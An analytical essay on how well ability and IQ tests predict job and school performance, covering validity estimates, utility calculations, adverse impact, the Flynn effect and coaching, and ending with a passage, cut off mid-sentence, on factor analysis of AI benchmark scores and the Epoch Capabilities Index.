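Job knowledge may affect supervisors' ratings more directly than the work itself does. *A Causal Analysis of Cognitive Ability, Job Knowledge, Job Performance* (Hunter, 1983) used 14 studies to compare a model in which job knowledge affects ratings only indirectly with one in which it affects them directly. *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance* (Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge, 1986) added job experience and analyzed four studies covering 1,474 people. According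 to Richardson and Norgate, ratings in that analysis correlated .3 with job knowledge and virtually zero with work samples. The second figure may be a path coefficient, the relation that remains when job knowledge is held constant. If so, supervisors rated skilled workers highly only to the extent that those workers also knew more.

An experiment avoids some of these problems because everyone does the same task under the same conditions. In *The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship*, 200 undergraduates took an ability test and a written test of job knowledge before running a simulated truck dispatching office. The paper reports that knowledge predicted their performance better than ability did, and that ability affected performance through knowledge. This supports the proposed mechanism, although a short simulation leaves out most of what happens in a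 job over several years.

If the mechanism is right, employers hiring experienced people would do better to test applicants' knowledge of the work. In the military results, validity did not fall with experience. It would have fallen if ability only made people learn sooner, because slower learners would catch up once everyone had mastered the job. So either those jobs always leave more to learn, or ability also affects how much people eventually know.

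### Confidence, family background and credentials

Richardson and Norgate propose other causes for the correlation between test scores and job performance. Confidence, motivation, stress and anxiety affect both, so they could produce a correlation even if the test measured no general ability. Social class could do the same, because children from better-off families are better prepared for the test, for the job and for dealing with a supervisor from a similar background. According to one estimate they cite, worry about rent and bills can lower a person's performance by the equivalent of 13 IQ points.

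Test anxiety is one such factor, but it can't be the whole explanation. Richardson and Norgate report a correlation of −.33 between test anxiety and test performance. If anxiety were the only link between test scores and job performance, the correlation between the two would be −.33 times the correlation between anxiety and job performance. To produce the .24 that Sackett and colleagues observed in the older studies, anxiety would have to correlate about −.73 with job performance, which is far stronger than almost any correlation psychologists find. To produce the .16 in this century's studies, the correlation would still have to be −.48. Several such factors together might explain a good deal more, but Richardson and Norgate do not estimate their combined effect.

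Credentials may also help explain why test scores predict job performance. High scorers tend to do well at school, and employers may give people with good degrees more training, better assignments and more senior mentors. These advantages then improve their work, which makes the prediction partly self-fulfilling. Richardson and Norgate raise a similar concern about the correlation of about .5 between IQ and occupational level, because schools and employers use school results to decide who enters which jobs.

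This explanation is more convincing for occupational level than for performance within a job. Most validity studies compare people who already hold the same job, and many of the GATB studies covered factory or clerical jobs in which few workers had degrees. If institutions create the correlation, it should also be lower in countries where employers rely less on such credentials. Richardson and Norgate cite a review that found much weaker correlations in China and the Middle East. Nye and colleagues found that correlations averaged .05 lower outside the United States, a difference that could be due to chance, but they grouped all other countries together.

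An employer can use the correlation whichever explanation is right, as long as the conditions that produce it continue. If favourable treatment of graduates caused the correlation, for example, a firm that changed how it trained people could lose it. Richardson and Norgate accept that it matters little which trait the tests measure if the aim is only prediction. They mainly object to using job performance to prove that IQ tests measure intelligence, and the rival explanations are a serious problem for that argument.

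### Do narrower abilities add to the forecast?

Defenders of general ability have long argued that tests of narrower abilities add almost no predictive power beyond it. In *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004), Schmidt and Hunter argue that even combinations of specific aptitudes tailored to a job predict no better than general ability alone.

Nye and colleagues think earlier researchers reached this conclusion because they tested the wrong abilities. Hiring tests mostly measure verbal and numerical ability, which correlate so strongly with the general factor that they add little new information. Processing speed and visual processing are less closely related to it. When Nye and colleagues added a set of narrow abilities to general ability, the share of variance explained rose by 16 percentage points for task performance and 33 points for training. By comparison, a correlation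 of .23 alone explains about 5 percent of the variance.

Increases this large may be unreliable. General ability correlated .85 with quantitative knowledge and .75 with reading and writing, and a regression can't easily separate predictors that overlap so much. Adding the narrow abilities to the equation made the weight for general ability negative, which would mean that, among people with equal narrow abilities, those with higher general ability did worse work. A statistical method designed for overlapping predictors brought that weight close to zero. The correlations also came from different studies of different people, so the combined table may not describe any real workforce.

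Matching the ability tested to the job made no detectable difference either. Quantitative ability, for example, should predict performance better among accountants than among people who rarely work with numbers, but such matches generally raised the correlation by only .02, which could be chance.

Single studies suggest smaller gains. Nye and colleagues cite a German analysis in which visual processing explained some variance beyond general ability, but no other narrow ability added even 1 percent. In an earlier study of Navy pilots, a test of visual, auditory and speed abilities added 8 to 10 percent for training outcomes. Narrow abilities are therefore worth testing for some jobs, but studies that give all the tests to the same people need to confirm the gains of 16 and 33 points.

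### What a validity coefficient is worth

The share of variance a test explains understates how useful the test can be to an employer who hires many people. Critics often judge validity by this share, which is the square of the correlation. Richardson and Norgate correctly note that even a correlation of .5 leaves 75 percent of the variance unexplained.

Suppose that test scores and job performance both follow the normal curve. The chance that someone above the median on the test is also above the median at work is then:

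probability = ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

The arcsine is in radians, and a validity of zero gives 50 percent, the same as a coin toss. The table shows the formula's results for the three best-known estimates. The last column shows how much money using the test is worth in an example explained below.

| Validity | Variance explained | Chance of above-median performance | Yearly gain per hire |
|---|---|---|---|
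| .22 | 5% | 57% | $3,500 |
| .31 | 10% | 60% | $5,000 |
| .51 | 26% | 67% | $8,200 |

With a correlation of .31 between test scores and job performance, four in ten people with above-median scores will be below-median workers. The test is therefore a poor basis for a confident judgment about any one applicant, but its small advantage adds up over hundreds of hires.

Personnel psychologists estimate the total with a utility formula:

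gain per hire per year = *r* × SD of performance in money × mean standard score of those hired

The formula works because each standard deviation on the test goes with *r* standard deviations of performance, on average. If a firm hires the top half of its applicants by score, those hired score an average of .80 standard deviations above the applicant mean. Suppose a worker one standard deviation above average in performance produces $20,000 a year more than an average one. A common rule of thumb puts this difference at 40 percent of salary or more, so $20,000 is reasonable for a job that pays $50,000. At a validity of .31, the gain is .31 × $20,000 × .80, or about $5,000 a year for each person hired. The cost of testing must be subtracted, but at $50 per applicant, testing two applicants for each hire costs only $100.

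The gain is proportional to *r*, not its square, so a test with a validity of .22 is worth 43 percent as much as one with a validity of .51, although it explains only about a fifth as much variance. The firm's selectivity matters just as much. If the firm hires only the top tenth of applicants, the mean standard score of those hired rises to 1.75, and a test with a validity of .22 brings in about $7,700, nearly as much as a test with a validity of .51 does when the firm hires half the applicants.

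These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The firm hires strictly from the top score down, and the people it chooses accept. If the best applicants take offers elsewhere, the mean score of those hired falls.
- Someone can put a money value on differences in performance. For a sales job this is feasible, but for a nurse or a manager it is largely a judgment, and any error in it carries straight through to the result.
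- Each extra point on the test is worth the same at every level, and the validity lasts as long as the worker stays. Hambrick and colleagues' results support the second part of this, while Nye and colleagues' lower correlations in delayed studies count against it.
- The alternative is to hire at random. Hardly any employer does this, so the true gain is the improvement over whatever method the firm already uses.

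The formula is much less reliable when applied to a whole economy. Richardson and Norgate cite a claim by Hunter and Schmidt that universal selection by IQ test would save the United States $80 billion a year. But a worker whom one firm rejects usually takes a job at another, so part of the first firm's gain is a loss to its competitors. If every employer used the test, they would still be hiring from the same workforce, and the country would gain only from moving able people into the jobs where ability makes the most difference.

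The estimated cost of replacing ability tests also depends on their validity. Hunter and Hunter calculated that using another method to fill entry-level federal jobs would cost from $3.12 billion a year for job tryouts, in which people are hired for a trial period, to $15.89 billion for selection by age. They gave ability tests a validity of .53, and job tryouts have a published validity of .44. If the true validity of ability tests is .31, job tryouts predict performance better, and the $3.12 billion loss becomes a gain before subtracting the cost of running the tryouts.

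### What the test adds to an interview, and the cost in group differences

Most employers who consider an ability test already interview their applicants. With Sackett and colleagues' values for structured interviews, the formula for combining two predictors gives a validity of .42 for the interview alone and .46 when an ability test of validity .31 is added. In the $20,000 example, that gain is worth about $700 per hire per year, compared with $5,000 for the test used alone. If the test's validity is only .22, the combined validity is .43 and the gain is worth about $200. With Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 figures, in which the test raised an interview's validity from .51 to .63, the gain would be worth about $1,900.

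The loss of diversity is easier to see in hiring rates than in average scores. If both groups' scores are equally spread, the average gap of .8 of a standard deviation between Black and white applicants means that a cut-off that half of the white applicants pass will admit about 21 percent of the Black applicants. The ratio of the two rates, called the adverse impact ratio, is .42. American regulators generally treat a ratio below .80 as a sign of adverse impact. With the same cut-off, the ratio would reach .80 only if the gap in scores were no more than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

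Hunter and Hunter defended the tests by arguing that Black workers do not generally perform better than their scores imply. Supervisors' ratings can't fully settle this if they are biased, as some evidence in Richardson and Norgate's review suggests. Even a test that predicts equally well for both groups can exclude many capable people. At a validity of .31, a score gap of .8 standard deviations implies a performance gap of only about .25. Hiring by score alone therefore separates the groups much more than their expected difference in performance would.

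Berry and colleagues examined whether employers have to accept this drawback in *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024). They used the revised validities for ability tests and the five other methods in Sackett and colleagues' 2023 article. Leaving out the ability test generally had little or no effect on the validity of the combination and substantially reduced adverse impact. Employers still had to give up some validity to reach an adverse impact ratio of .80, because the other methods also produce group differences.

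Their conclusion applies to employers who want to predict job performance and can use several of the other methods. It applies less to firms with long training programmes, where Sackett and colleagues still regard ability as the best available predictor.

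## Can a test predict without a theory of what it measures?

None of the validity estimates between .22 and .51 came from a theory of intelligence, which suggests that psychologists can establish how well a test predicts without settling what it measures. The opposing view is that people need some theory to choose what to predict, use the test somewhere new or work out why a prediction failed.

### Forecasting from past results

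The argument for prediction without theory is that a forecast needs only a stable relation between the score and the outcome. Anyone with enough records of both can estimate that relation without knowing what the score measures. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give the example of an employer who doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but who may find that a block test predicts something he does care about. They also imagine a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an examination. The correlation and a description of the study are enough to judge the test's predictive validity. It makes sense to ask for other evidence only if someone also claims that the test measures anxiety.

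The psychologist Edwin Boring had taken a similar position in 1923. His article *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* proposed defining intelligence, for the time being, as the capacity to do well on intelligence tests. Researchers could then extend the definition by finding out what else the scores correlated with. Boring mentioned competent army surgeons who had scored low. This is consistent with his definition, because the surgeons had the knowledge and skill their work required and the test measured something narrower. But Boring did not keep to his definition. In the same article he compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, and concluded that it is largely predetermined by age five.

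Later defenders of the tests also appealed to results. In 1994 Linda Gottfredson drafted a public statement, signed by 52 researchers, which held that whatever IQ tests measure is of great practical and social importance. Even Walter Lippmann, the journalist who was the tests' best-known early critic, thought in *The Abuse Of The Tests* (1922) that they might be a considerable help in sorting children into school classes. He objected to the larger claims made for them. In another article in the same series, he imagined a committee of sports experts ordered to devise a one-hour test of every man's true athletic capacity for his whole career, and thought the claims for many intelligence tests were no less ambitious.

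Paul Meehl had provided the best evidence for relying on past results a year before his article with Cronbach. His 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed studies that compared how well clinicians and simple formulas predicted outcomes such as success in training or return to prison. The formulas generally did at least as well. They were fitted to past cases and contained no explanation of why people succeed or fail, whereas the clinicians could use theories.

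### Where an explanation becomes necessary

Meehl also described a case in which an observer should overrule the formula. Suppose the formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening, but the observer learns that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the records. The observer can correct the prediction only because he knows how a broken leg would keep someone from getting to the cinema.

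Cronbach and Meehl make this point about tests more generally. A counsellor often has to forecast how someone will behave in a situation that no study has covered. The correlation with sweating palms doesn't help unless the counsellor has some idea of what else the test should predict, which the theory that it measures anxiety provides. Their most detailed example is a scale from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality questionnaire. Its developers derived the scale from hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors and students who dropped out of high school. Cronbach and Meehl challenge the reader to write a description of behaviour that covers both the hunters and the actors. They say that any clinician familiar with the questionnaire would have guessed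 all of these results from a rough idea of the personality behind the scores. The example would be more convincing if clinicians had recorded their guesses in advance, since results often look predictable afterwards.

The choice of criterion raises a different problem. Among the salespeople in Richardson and Norgate's review, ability predicted supervisors' ratings but hardly predicted sales. The coefficients don't show which of these a firm should care about. To decide, the firm needs a view of what the job is for and what supervisors respond to. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who called a patient rigid partly because the man had straightened a desk blotter. If a researcher used that judgment to validate a test of rigidity, the criterion would be no better a measure of rigidity than the test.

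Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations for a failed forecast: the test doesn't measure the attribute, the theory behind the forecast is wrong, or the study was badly designed. For example, validity coefficients for job performance are lower in newer studies than in the older GATB studies. The scores may now reflect something different, ability may matter less to the work that supervisors rate, or the newer studies may cover applicants who are more alike. The coefficients are compatible with all three explanations. An employer deciding whether to rely on the test for another ten years would want to know which is right, because a change in the work could continue, while a fault in the studies would mean that validity hadn't fallen at all.

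*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues for a stricter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, researchers should validate a test by studying how the attribute produces the scores, not how the scores correlate with other things. If Thomson was right that tests sample many independent processes, then by this definition an IQ test is not a valid measure of a single general ability, however well it predicts grades. But the definition concerns measurement, and the paper gives no reason why a school that only wants a forecast should need a test that is valid in this sense.

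Cronbach and Meehl also allow a construct, their word for the attribute behind a score, to begin as little more than a summary of which results go together and a guess about which others will fit. The Strong Vocational Interest Blank, a questionnaire, assumes that young people will be satisfied in an occupation if they share the interests of those already happy in it. Students with high engineering scores were mostly in engineering careers 19 years later. If thirty of the questionnaire's scales had passed such a test, they argue, it would be unreasonable to have no confidence in the thirty-first. The assumption about shared interests extends the evidence to a new occupation without explaining what an interest is. The strongest case against theory-free prediction is therefore that prediction needs a working explanation of this kind, which doesn't require a settled theory of intelligence.

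### How far the comparison with thermometers goes

Thermometers are the usual example of an instrument that was useful before anyone understood what it measured. Scientists relied on them throughout the eighteenth century, when many believed that heat was a weightless fluid. According to Cronbach and Meehl, the only reason to trust a column of mercury at first was that it rose when things felt hotter. The thermometer came to replace the sense of touch because observers agreed more closely on its readings than on how hot something felt, and because different samples of the same material melted at almost the same reading. The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, came later.

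Cronbach and Meehl see the same development in Binet's intelligence scale. Psychologists first valued it because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgments, and would have discarded it otherwise. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists trusted the score and looked for what had distorted the teachers' judgment.

Hasok Chang's history of thermometry, *Inventing Temperature* (2004), explains how investigators improved thermometers without a settled theory. They couldn't check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms without another thermometer already known to be accurate. In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested for consistency by comparing thermometers of the same type that differed in construction. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers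 filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air.

The comparison holds in that psychologists can run similar checks. They can compare how different test batteries rank people, and large batteries rank them in almost exactly the same order. They can also replace a poor first criterion with a better one.

The comparison with thermometers fails in other respects. Scientists could calibrate a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, which give nearly the same readings anywhere if the air pressure is the same. No person or task has a fixed amount of intelligence, so an IQ score only shows where someone stands relative to a sample of other people, and that sample goes out of date. Lippmann's *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* similarly contrasts intelligence with length and weight, which people have learned to isolate in soldiers, bricks or molecules alike. Thermometer readings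 also fit simple laws, such as the nearly straight-line relation between temperature and the pressure of a gas, whereas most correlations between ability tests and later outcomes lie between about .2 and .5. Psychologists therefore had weaker grounds for preferring IQ scores to teachers' judgements than physicists had for preferring mercury thermometers to touch. People also practise for tests, which has no equivalent in measuring the temperature of water.

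### Four conditions for a forecast without theory

Suppose *x* is a test score, *y* is the outcome, and θ stands for whatever real differences between people connect the two. If the score has no effect of its own on the outcome, the probability of an outcome given a score is:

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*y* | θ) P(*x* | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(*x* | θ) P(θ)

The vertical bar means "given", and the sums run over all values of θ. An employer who has recorded enough scores and outcomes can estimate the left side directly, without knowing what θ is. But the estimate will hold for new applicants only if the three terms on the right stay the same. P(θ) depends on who takes the test, P(*x* | θ) on how test-takers' qualities turn into scores, and P(*y* | θ) on what counts as success and what it takes to achieve it.

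An example shows what happens when one of these changes. Half of a firm's applicants are strong and half are weak. Strong applicants pass the test 80 percent of the time and weak ones 30 percent. If hired, 70 percent of the strong and 40 percent of the weak succeed at the job. The table compares the success rate from hiring at random with the rate from hiring only those who pass.

| Situation | Success rate if hired at random | Success rate among those who pass |
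|---|---|---|
| Original records | 55% | 62% |
| Only 20% of applicants are strong | 46% | 52% |
| The job changes, and only 50% of the strong succeed | 45% | 47% |
| Coaching raises the weak applicants' pass rate to 70% | 55% | 56% |

In the last three rows, a firm that relied on its old records would still expect 62 percent. Coaching is especially hard to notice. The applicants are as good overall as before and more of them pass, but the firm can now learn almost nothing about them from a pass.

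A small number of past cases gives only a rough estimate of the correlation, as in the GATB studies. Even with 1,000 cases, an observed correlation of .25 is compatible with a true value from about .19 to .31. More cases do not help if they come from a period when the job or the applicants were different.

The formula also assumes that the score itself does not change the outcome. That assumption fails if employers give high scorers better training, as Richardson and Norgate suspect they do.

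The condition about similar test-takers matters because a test can measure ability equally well in two groups while the same score predicts different outcomes in each. Measurement invariance means that a score has the same relation to the attribute in every group. Suppose a test meets this standard in two groups whose average ability differs by one standard deviation, and has a reliability of .80 in each. For people who score exactly halfway between the two averages, the best estimate of true ability is 0.1 standard deviations above that point in the higher group and 0.1 below it in the lower group, because a middling score is a little more likely to reflect bad luck in the higher group and good luck in the lower. The same score therefore forecasts slightly different outcomes in the two groups. Lubinski (2025) describes valid indicators of future learning and work performance as predictively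 unbiased, meaning that a given score forecasts the same result whichever group a person comes from. This is valuable to an employer, but the example shows that it is not evidence that the test measures the same thing in each group.

An organization can check these conditions by collecting new outcomes, but until those arrive it relies on a forecast that may be wrong. The wait is perhaps a year for a hiring test, and five years for a test at age 11 that predicts examinations at 16. Someone who knows roughly what θ is can anticipate such errors earlier. For instance, if the test rewards familiarity with a certain type of puzzle and a book of such puzzles becomes a bestseller, the scores will soon be less informative.

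### When a whole generation's scores rise

*Rising Scores on Intelligence Tests* (Neisser, 1997) puts the twentieth-century rise in average IQ scores, known as the Flynn effect, at about three points per decade. A 2014 meta-analysis of 285 studies, cited in Simply Psychology's *The Flynn Effect*, put the rate at 2.31 points. The effect is named after James Flynn, a political scientist who collected data from 14 countries in 1987 and found gains of 5 to 25 points in a single generation.

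The size of these gains made them hard to interpret as a rise in intelligence. If the average rises by 20 points and the spread stays the same, the share of people above the old score of 130 goes from 2.3 percent to about 25 percent. An elevenfold increase in gifted people should have been noticeable, but Flynn found no sign of it in the record of inventions and discoveries. He had also pointed out in 1984 that American IQ scores had risen over a period in which SAT scores fell, though part of the fall came from more students from ordinary schools taking the SAT. In *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, Flynn presents a choice between two conclusions: that children today greatly exceed their parents in intelligence, or that IQ tests sometimes measure intelligence badly. In 1987 he favoured the second answer. Graham (2001), a university summary of the debate, quotes his hypothesis that the tests measure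 only a correlate with a weak causal link to intelligence, and adds that he thought abstract problem solving had improved.

The tests can still predict within a generation despite this. Suppose everyone's score rises by 15 points, or one standard deviation, because children have become used to abstract puzzles, and their schoolwork does not improve. The correlation between scores and grades is still .44, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences between pupils unchanged. But a school that used its old records to forecast grades would expect the average pupil to do .44 standard deviations better than before, and its forecasts for the class would be too high by that amount on average. A correlation among people tested at the same time therefore cannot show what a rise in scores over time means.

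Beaujean (2014) explains that researchers comparing generations usually assume a test measures the same thing in the same way in both, which rules out from the start that the questions have become easier or harder. For example, a vocabulary question about the word "virus" probably became easier when people began to read about computer viruses, regardless of any change in their verbal ability.

Researchers can test this assumption because, in a model with one general factor, a rise in underlying ability should raise scores on each test in proportion to that test's loading. Vocabulary had a loading of .72 in the Scottish data. If vocabulary scores rose by 3 points because of the general factor, that factor must have risen by 3/.72, or about 4.2 points. No loading can exceed 1, so no other test should have gained more than 4.2 points. But scores on Raven's matrices rose by as much as 15 points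 in much less time.

A single factor may be too simple an explanation, since narrower abilities could also have risen. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) examined this possibility in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, using five tests from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia. If a test measures the same abilities in both generations, gains in those abilities should account for all the gains in scores. But scores on some subtests had risen by more or less than the underlying factors allowed, and the team concluded that the assumption of measurement invariance was untenable. This is good evidence that part of the rise is specific to particular tests, but it does not rule out a real improvement in some abilities.

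Armstrong and Woodley (2014) argue that none of the rise is in *g*. One of their two lines of evidence uses a method of Jensen's, in which researchers correlate the size of the gain on each test in a battery with that test's loading on *g*. This is less informative than the approach of Wicherts and colleagues. A battery has perhaps a dozen tests, so one unusual test can change the result, and a large gain in a narrow ability could hide a smaller one in *g*.

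The rise also causes practical problems, because publishers set the average at 100 using a sample from a particular year. At three points per decade, people who take a test with norms set 20 years ago will average 106. If a service is open only to people who score below 70, 2.3 percent of the population would qualify under new norms, but only about 0.8 percent would under the old ones. The old norms would exclude nearly two thirds of the people who should qualify.

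Psychologists could correct for this by subtracting three points per decade, which would be a forecast based on past results without a theory. This correction would have worked for much of the twentieth century. But *IQ decline and Piaget* (Flynn and Shayer, 2017) reports that scores in the Nordic countries fell after 1995, at a rate equivalent to 6.85 points over thirty years, while scores in the United States kept rising by 0.3 points a year through 2014. The correction would now adjust Nordic scores in the wrong direction, and without an agreed explanation of the original rise, nobody had a firm basis for predicting where it would stop.

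### Practice and coaching

People who take a similar test again usually score higher. If everyone gains the same amount, validity doesn't change. But some people gain more than others, and only some applicants have taken the test before.

Suppose a test has a validity of .40, and practice raises people's scores by different amounts. If the standard deviation of these gains is half that of the original scores, and the gains are unrelated to both the original scores and job performance, validity falls to .40/√1.25, or about .36. If the gains vary as much as the original scores, validity falls to about .28. Uneven practice therefore makes a test less predictive but not useless, as long as the scores still reflect the same qualities.

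A test can also stop predicting when people retake it. In 2007 Filip Lievens, Charlie Reeve and Eric Heggestad analysed the scores of 941 candidates in a high-stakes selection setting, some of whom had taken the test twice. The first scores showed no measurement bias. The second scores reflected general ability less and memory more, and they no longer predicted the criterion. A plausible reason is that remembering earlier questions helps on the test but does little for later performance. This is one study of one selection procedure, and people who retake a test are often those who did badly at first, which narrows the range of scores. The study shows that higher scores can come with worse predictions, but not that retesting always destroys validity.

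Cronbach and Meehl cite a distinction by the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. If coaching improves both a pupil's scores and their schoolwork, the test is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning, but it is a poor one if only the scores improve. A school has to look at later work to tell which has happened, because scores rise in both cases. A working explanation of the gains can at least suggest a precaution. If pupils are remembering particular questions, a second version with new questions should remove most of the gains, but it will not help if they have learned a general method for solving that type of question.

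### Deciding about one person

In the Netherlands, IQ scores help determine who can enter special education or receive some kinds of care. Van Hoogdalem and Bosman, in *Intelligence tests and the individual* (2024), argue that this policy is unjustified. They accept that the tests are valid and reliable for groups, but deny that either property holds for a single person.

*Routine Psychological Testing of the Individual Is Not Valid* (Gomes, de Araujo and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical version of this objection. It relies on ergodicity, the condition under which a pattern across many people at one time matches the pattern in one person over time. Psychological data often violate this condition. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones, but any one typist makes more errors when typing faster. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh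 and van Heerden) similarly argues that a model of differences between people does not describe what causes one person's answers.

This is a serious objection to using *g* to explain a child's mind, but a weaker one to forecasting. A forecast that 65 percent of pupils with above-average scores will get above-average grades describes a frequency within that group, not how any one pupil would change over time. Similarly, an insurer can price a policy without knowing when a particular customer will die.

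The criticism applies more strongly to strict cut-offs. Even with a reliability of .95, an IQ score has a standard error of 3.4 points, so a 95 percent interval extends almost 7 points in each direction. A child who scores 73 could easily have scored 68 on another day. If the cut-off is 70, random error could decide whether that child gets help.

Hemker, Timmerman and colleagues (2025), in *On the usefulness of testing intelligence*, agree that measurement error and a child's circumstances are real concerns, but they find the case for abandoning the tests too absolute. They recommend combining scores with other valid information under decision rules fixed in advance. They argue that without standardized tests, professionals would have to rely on more subjective methods and would make more mistakes. Meehl's comparisons of formulas with clinicians support this argument. Judgments that teachers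 or psychologists made without a test would also contain error, and that error would be harder to measure.

But neither side's argument settles whether a low score should qualify a child for special education. The correlations between IQ and grades help identify children who are likely to struggle in an ordinary school, but not which of them would do better in a special one. A child with a score of 80 might benefit more than a child with a score of 65. To find out who benefits, researchers would have to compare children with similar scores who did and did not get a place in a special school.

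## Do AI benchmark scores rise and fall together as human test scores do?

AI benchmark results can be laid out like human test scores, with a row for each model instead of each person and a column for each benchmark instead of each test. Researchers can therefore correlate any two columns and run the same factor analysis. Most of this research covers large language models, which learn to predict the next word in a text. The smallest have under a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the largest have a trillion or more.

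Scores on capability benchmarks, such as those for mathematics, coding or general knowledge, correlate positively across models, much as mental test scores do across people. The six correlations between human tests in the Scottish data averaged .44, while the average correlations between benchmarks in the studies below range from .56 to .79. The first dimension that factor analysis extracts from benchmark scores captures how well a model does overall. Researchers disagree about how far it reflects a general ability, because larger and newer models do better at almost everything.

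### The first studies

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews the early work, including a study by Burnell and colleagues (2023) of 29 language models released between June 2021 and January 2023. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of .56. Burnell and colleagues extracted three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension explained the most shared variance, 33 percent, and correlated .70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count. The three-factor solution fitted poorly by the usual standards, as they had expected with so few language models, so the study is weak evidence about how many abilities there are.

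Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed 591 AI models and found an average correlation of .73 between benchmarks. They tried to sort the benchmarks into abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no statistical model of this kind fitted acceptably. They got an acceptable fit with a general factor and one narrower factor that covered knowledge, reading and writing. The general factor, which they called artificial general ability, accounted for 66 percent of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 50 percent in human test batteries. Parameter count explained about a quarter of the differences between AI models on the general factor.

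Ruan and colleagues (2024) focused more on forecasting. They used principal component analysis, which also reduces scores on many benchmarks to a few dimensions but does not separate out error specific to one benchmark. Across 77 models and seven benchmarks, the first component explained about 80 percent of the variance and the first three explained 97 percent. They used only the scores of weaker models to forecast how stronger ones would do on harder tasks. The components gave better forecasts than parameter count or training computation.

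Later data show the same pattern. *Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a median correlation of .73 across 17 benchmarks (15 in its description of the method). The median was .79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and .68 for those in different categories. A model's score on one mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark only slightly better than its rank on a coding benchmark.

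Epoch AI warns that these correlations depend on which models developers have tested. If a benchmark has results for models from 2019 to 2025, almost any other benchmark will rank the oldest and newest the same way. Including such a wide range of models raises the correlation, which is the reverse of range restriction. Suppose two benchmarks correlate .50 among models released in the same few months. If scores are spread three times as widely across all models, the standard range correction gives a correlation of .87 for the full set.

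### How the Epoch Capabilities Index fits one scale

Few models have taken every benchmark, and old benchmarks become too easy to separate new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with both problems by estimating the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for a model's general ability. The equation is:

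score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When ability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73 percent, and a model two units above should score 88 percent. With a slope of 2, a model only one unit above should score 88 percent. A benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty has a low slope, because scores on it rise gradually as models improve.

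A small example shows how the method compares models that took different benchmarks. Suppose all three benchmarks below have a slope of 1.

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Benchmark C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 88% | 50% | not tested |
| Model Y | not tested | 73% | 27% |

Model X is two units above benchmark A and level with benchmark B, so B is two units harder than A. Model Y is one unit above B, which puts it three units above A and one unit above X. The equation predicts that Y would score 95 percent on A, on which it was never tested. Benchmark C is one unit above Y, and so two units above X, which means X should score about 12 percent on it.

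Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Their program finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense language puzzles, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an ability of 2.65.

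The published index uses the same method on data that Epoch AI keeps updating, but its results are in different units. On the paper's scale, the ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change once, they found that it almost doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

A single number reproduces most of the scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the equation explained an average of 81 percent of the variance. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one for identifying where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second dimension of this kind in almost the same data and named it "Claudiness".

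The method assumes a single dimension, so its good fit is not evidence that models have a single general ability. If each benchmark drew on many separate skills, as in Thomson's theory of bonds, one number could summarize the scores about equally well. The index also depends on which benchmarks are included, just as the general factor from a small battery of human tests depends on the tests chosen. Ho and colleagues note that their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the research and employs two of the paper's five authors. Epoch AI nevertheless describes the index as its own independent product.

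### Do economic benchmarks measure something separate?

Some newer benchmarks imitate paid work. If they measure something that general benchmarks miss, a buyer should look at them separately. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, used two tests to check whether they do and got opposite answers.

The data came from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model through the same procedure. Zhu captured it on 6 July 2026, about an hour after saving an analysis plan with four hypotheses, according to the timestamps on the working files. It had 548 configurations, each consisting of one model at one reasoning setting, of which 421 had enough scores to keep. Four of the twelve benchmarks were economic:

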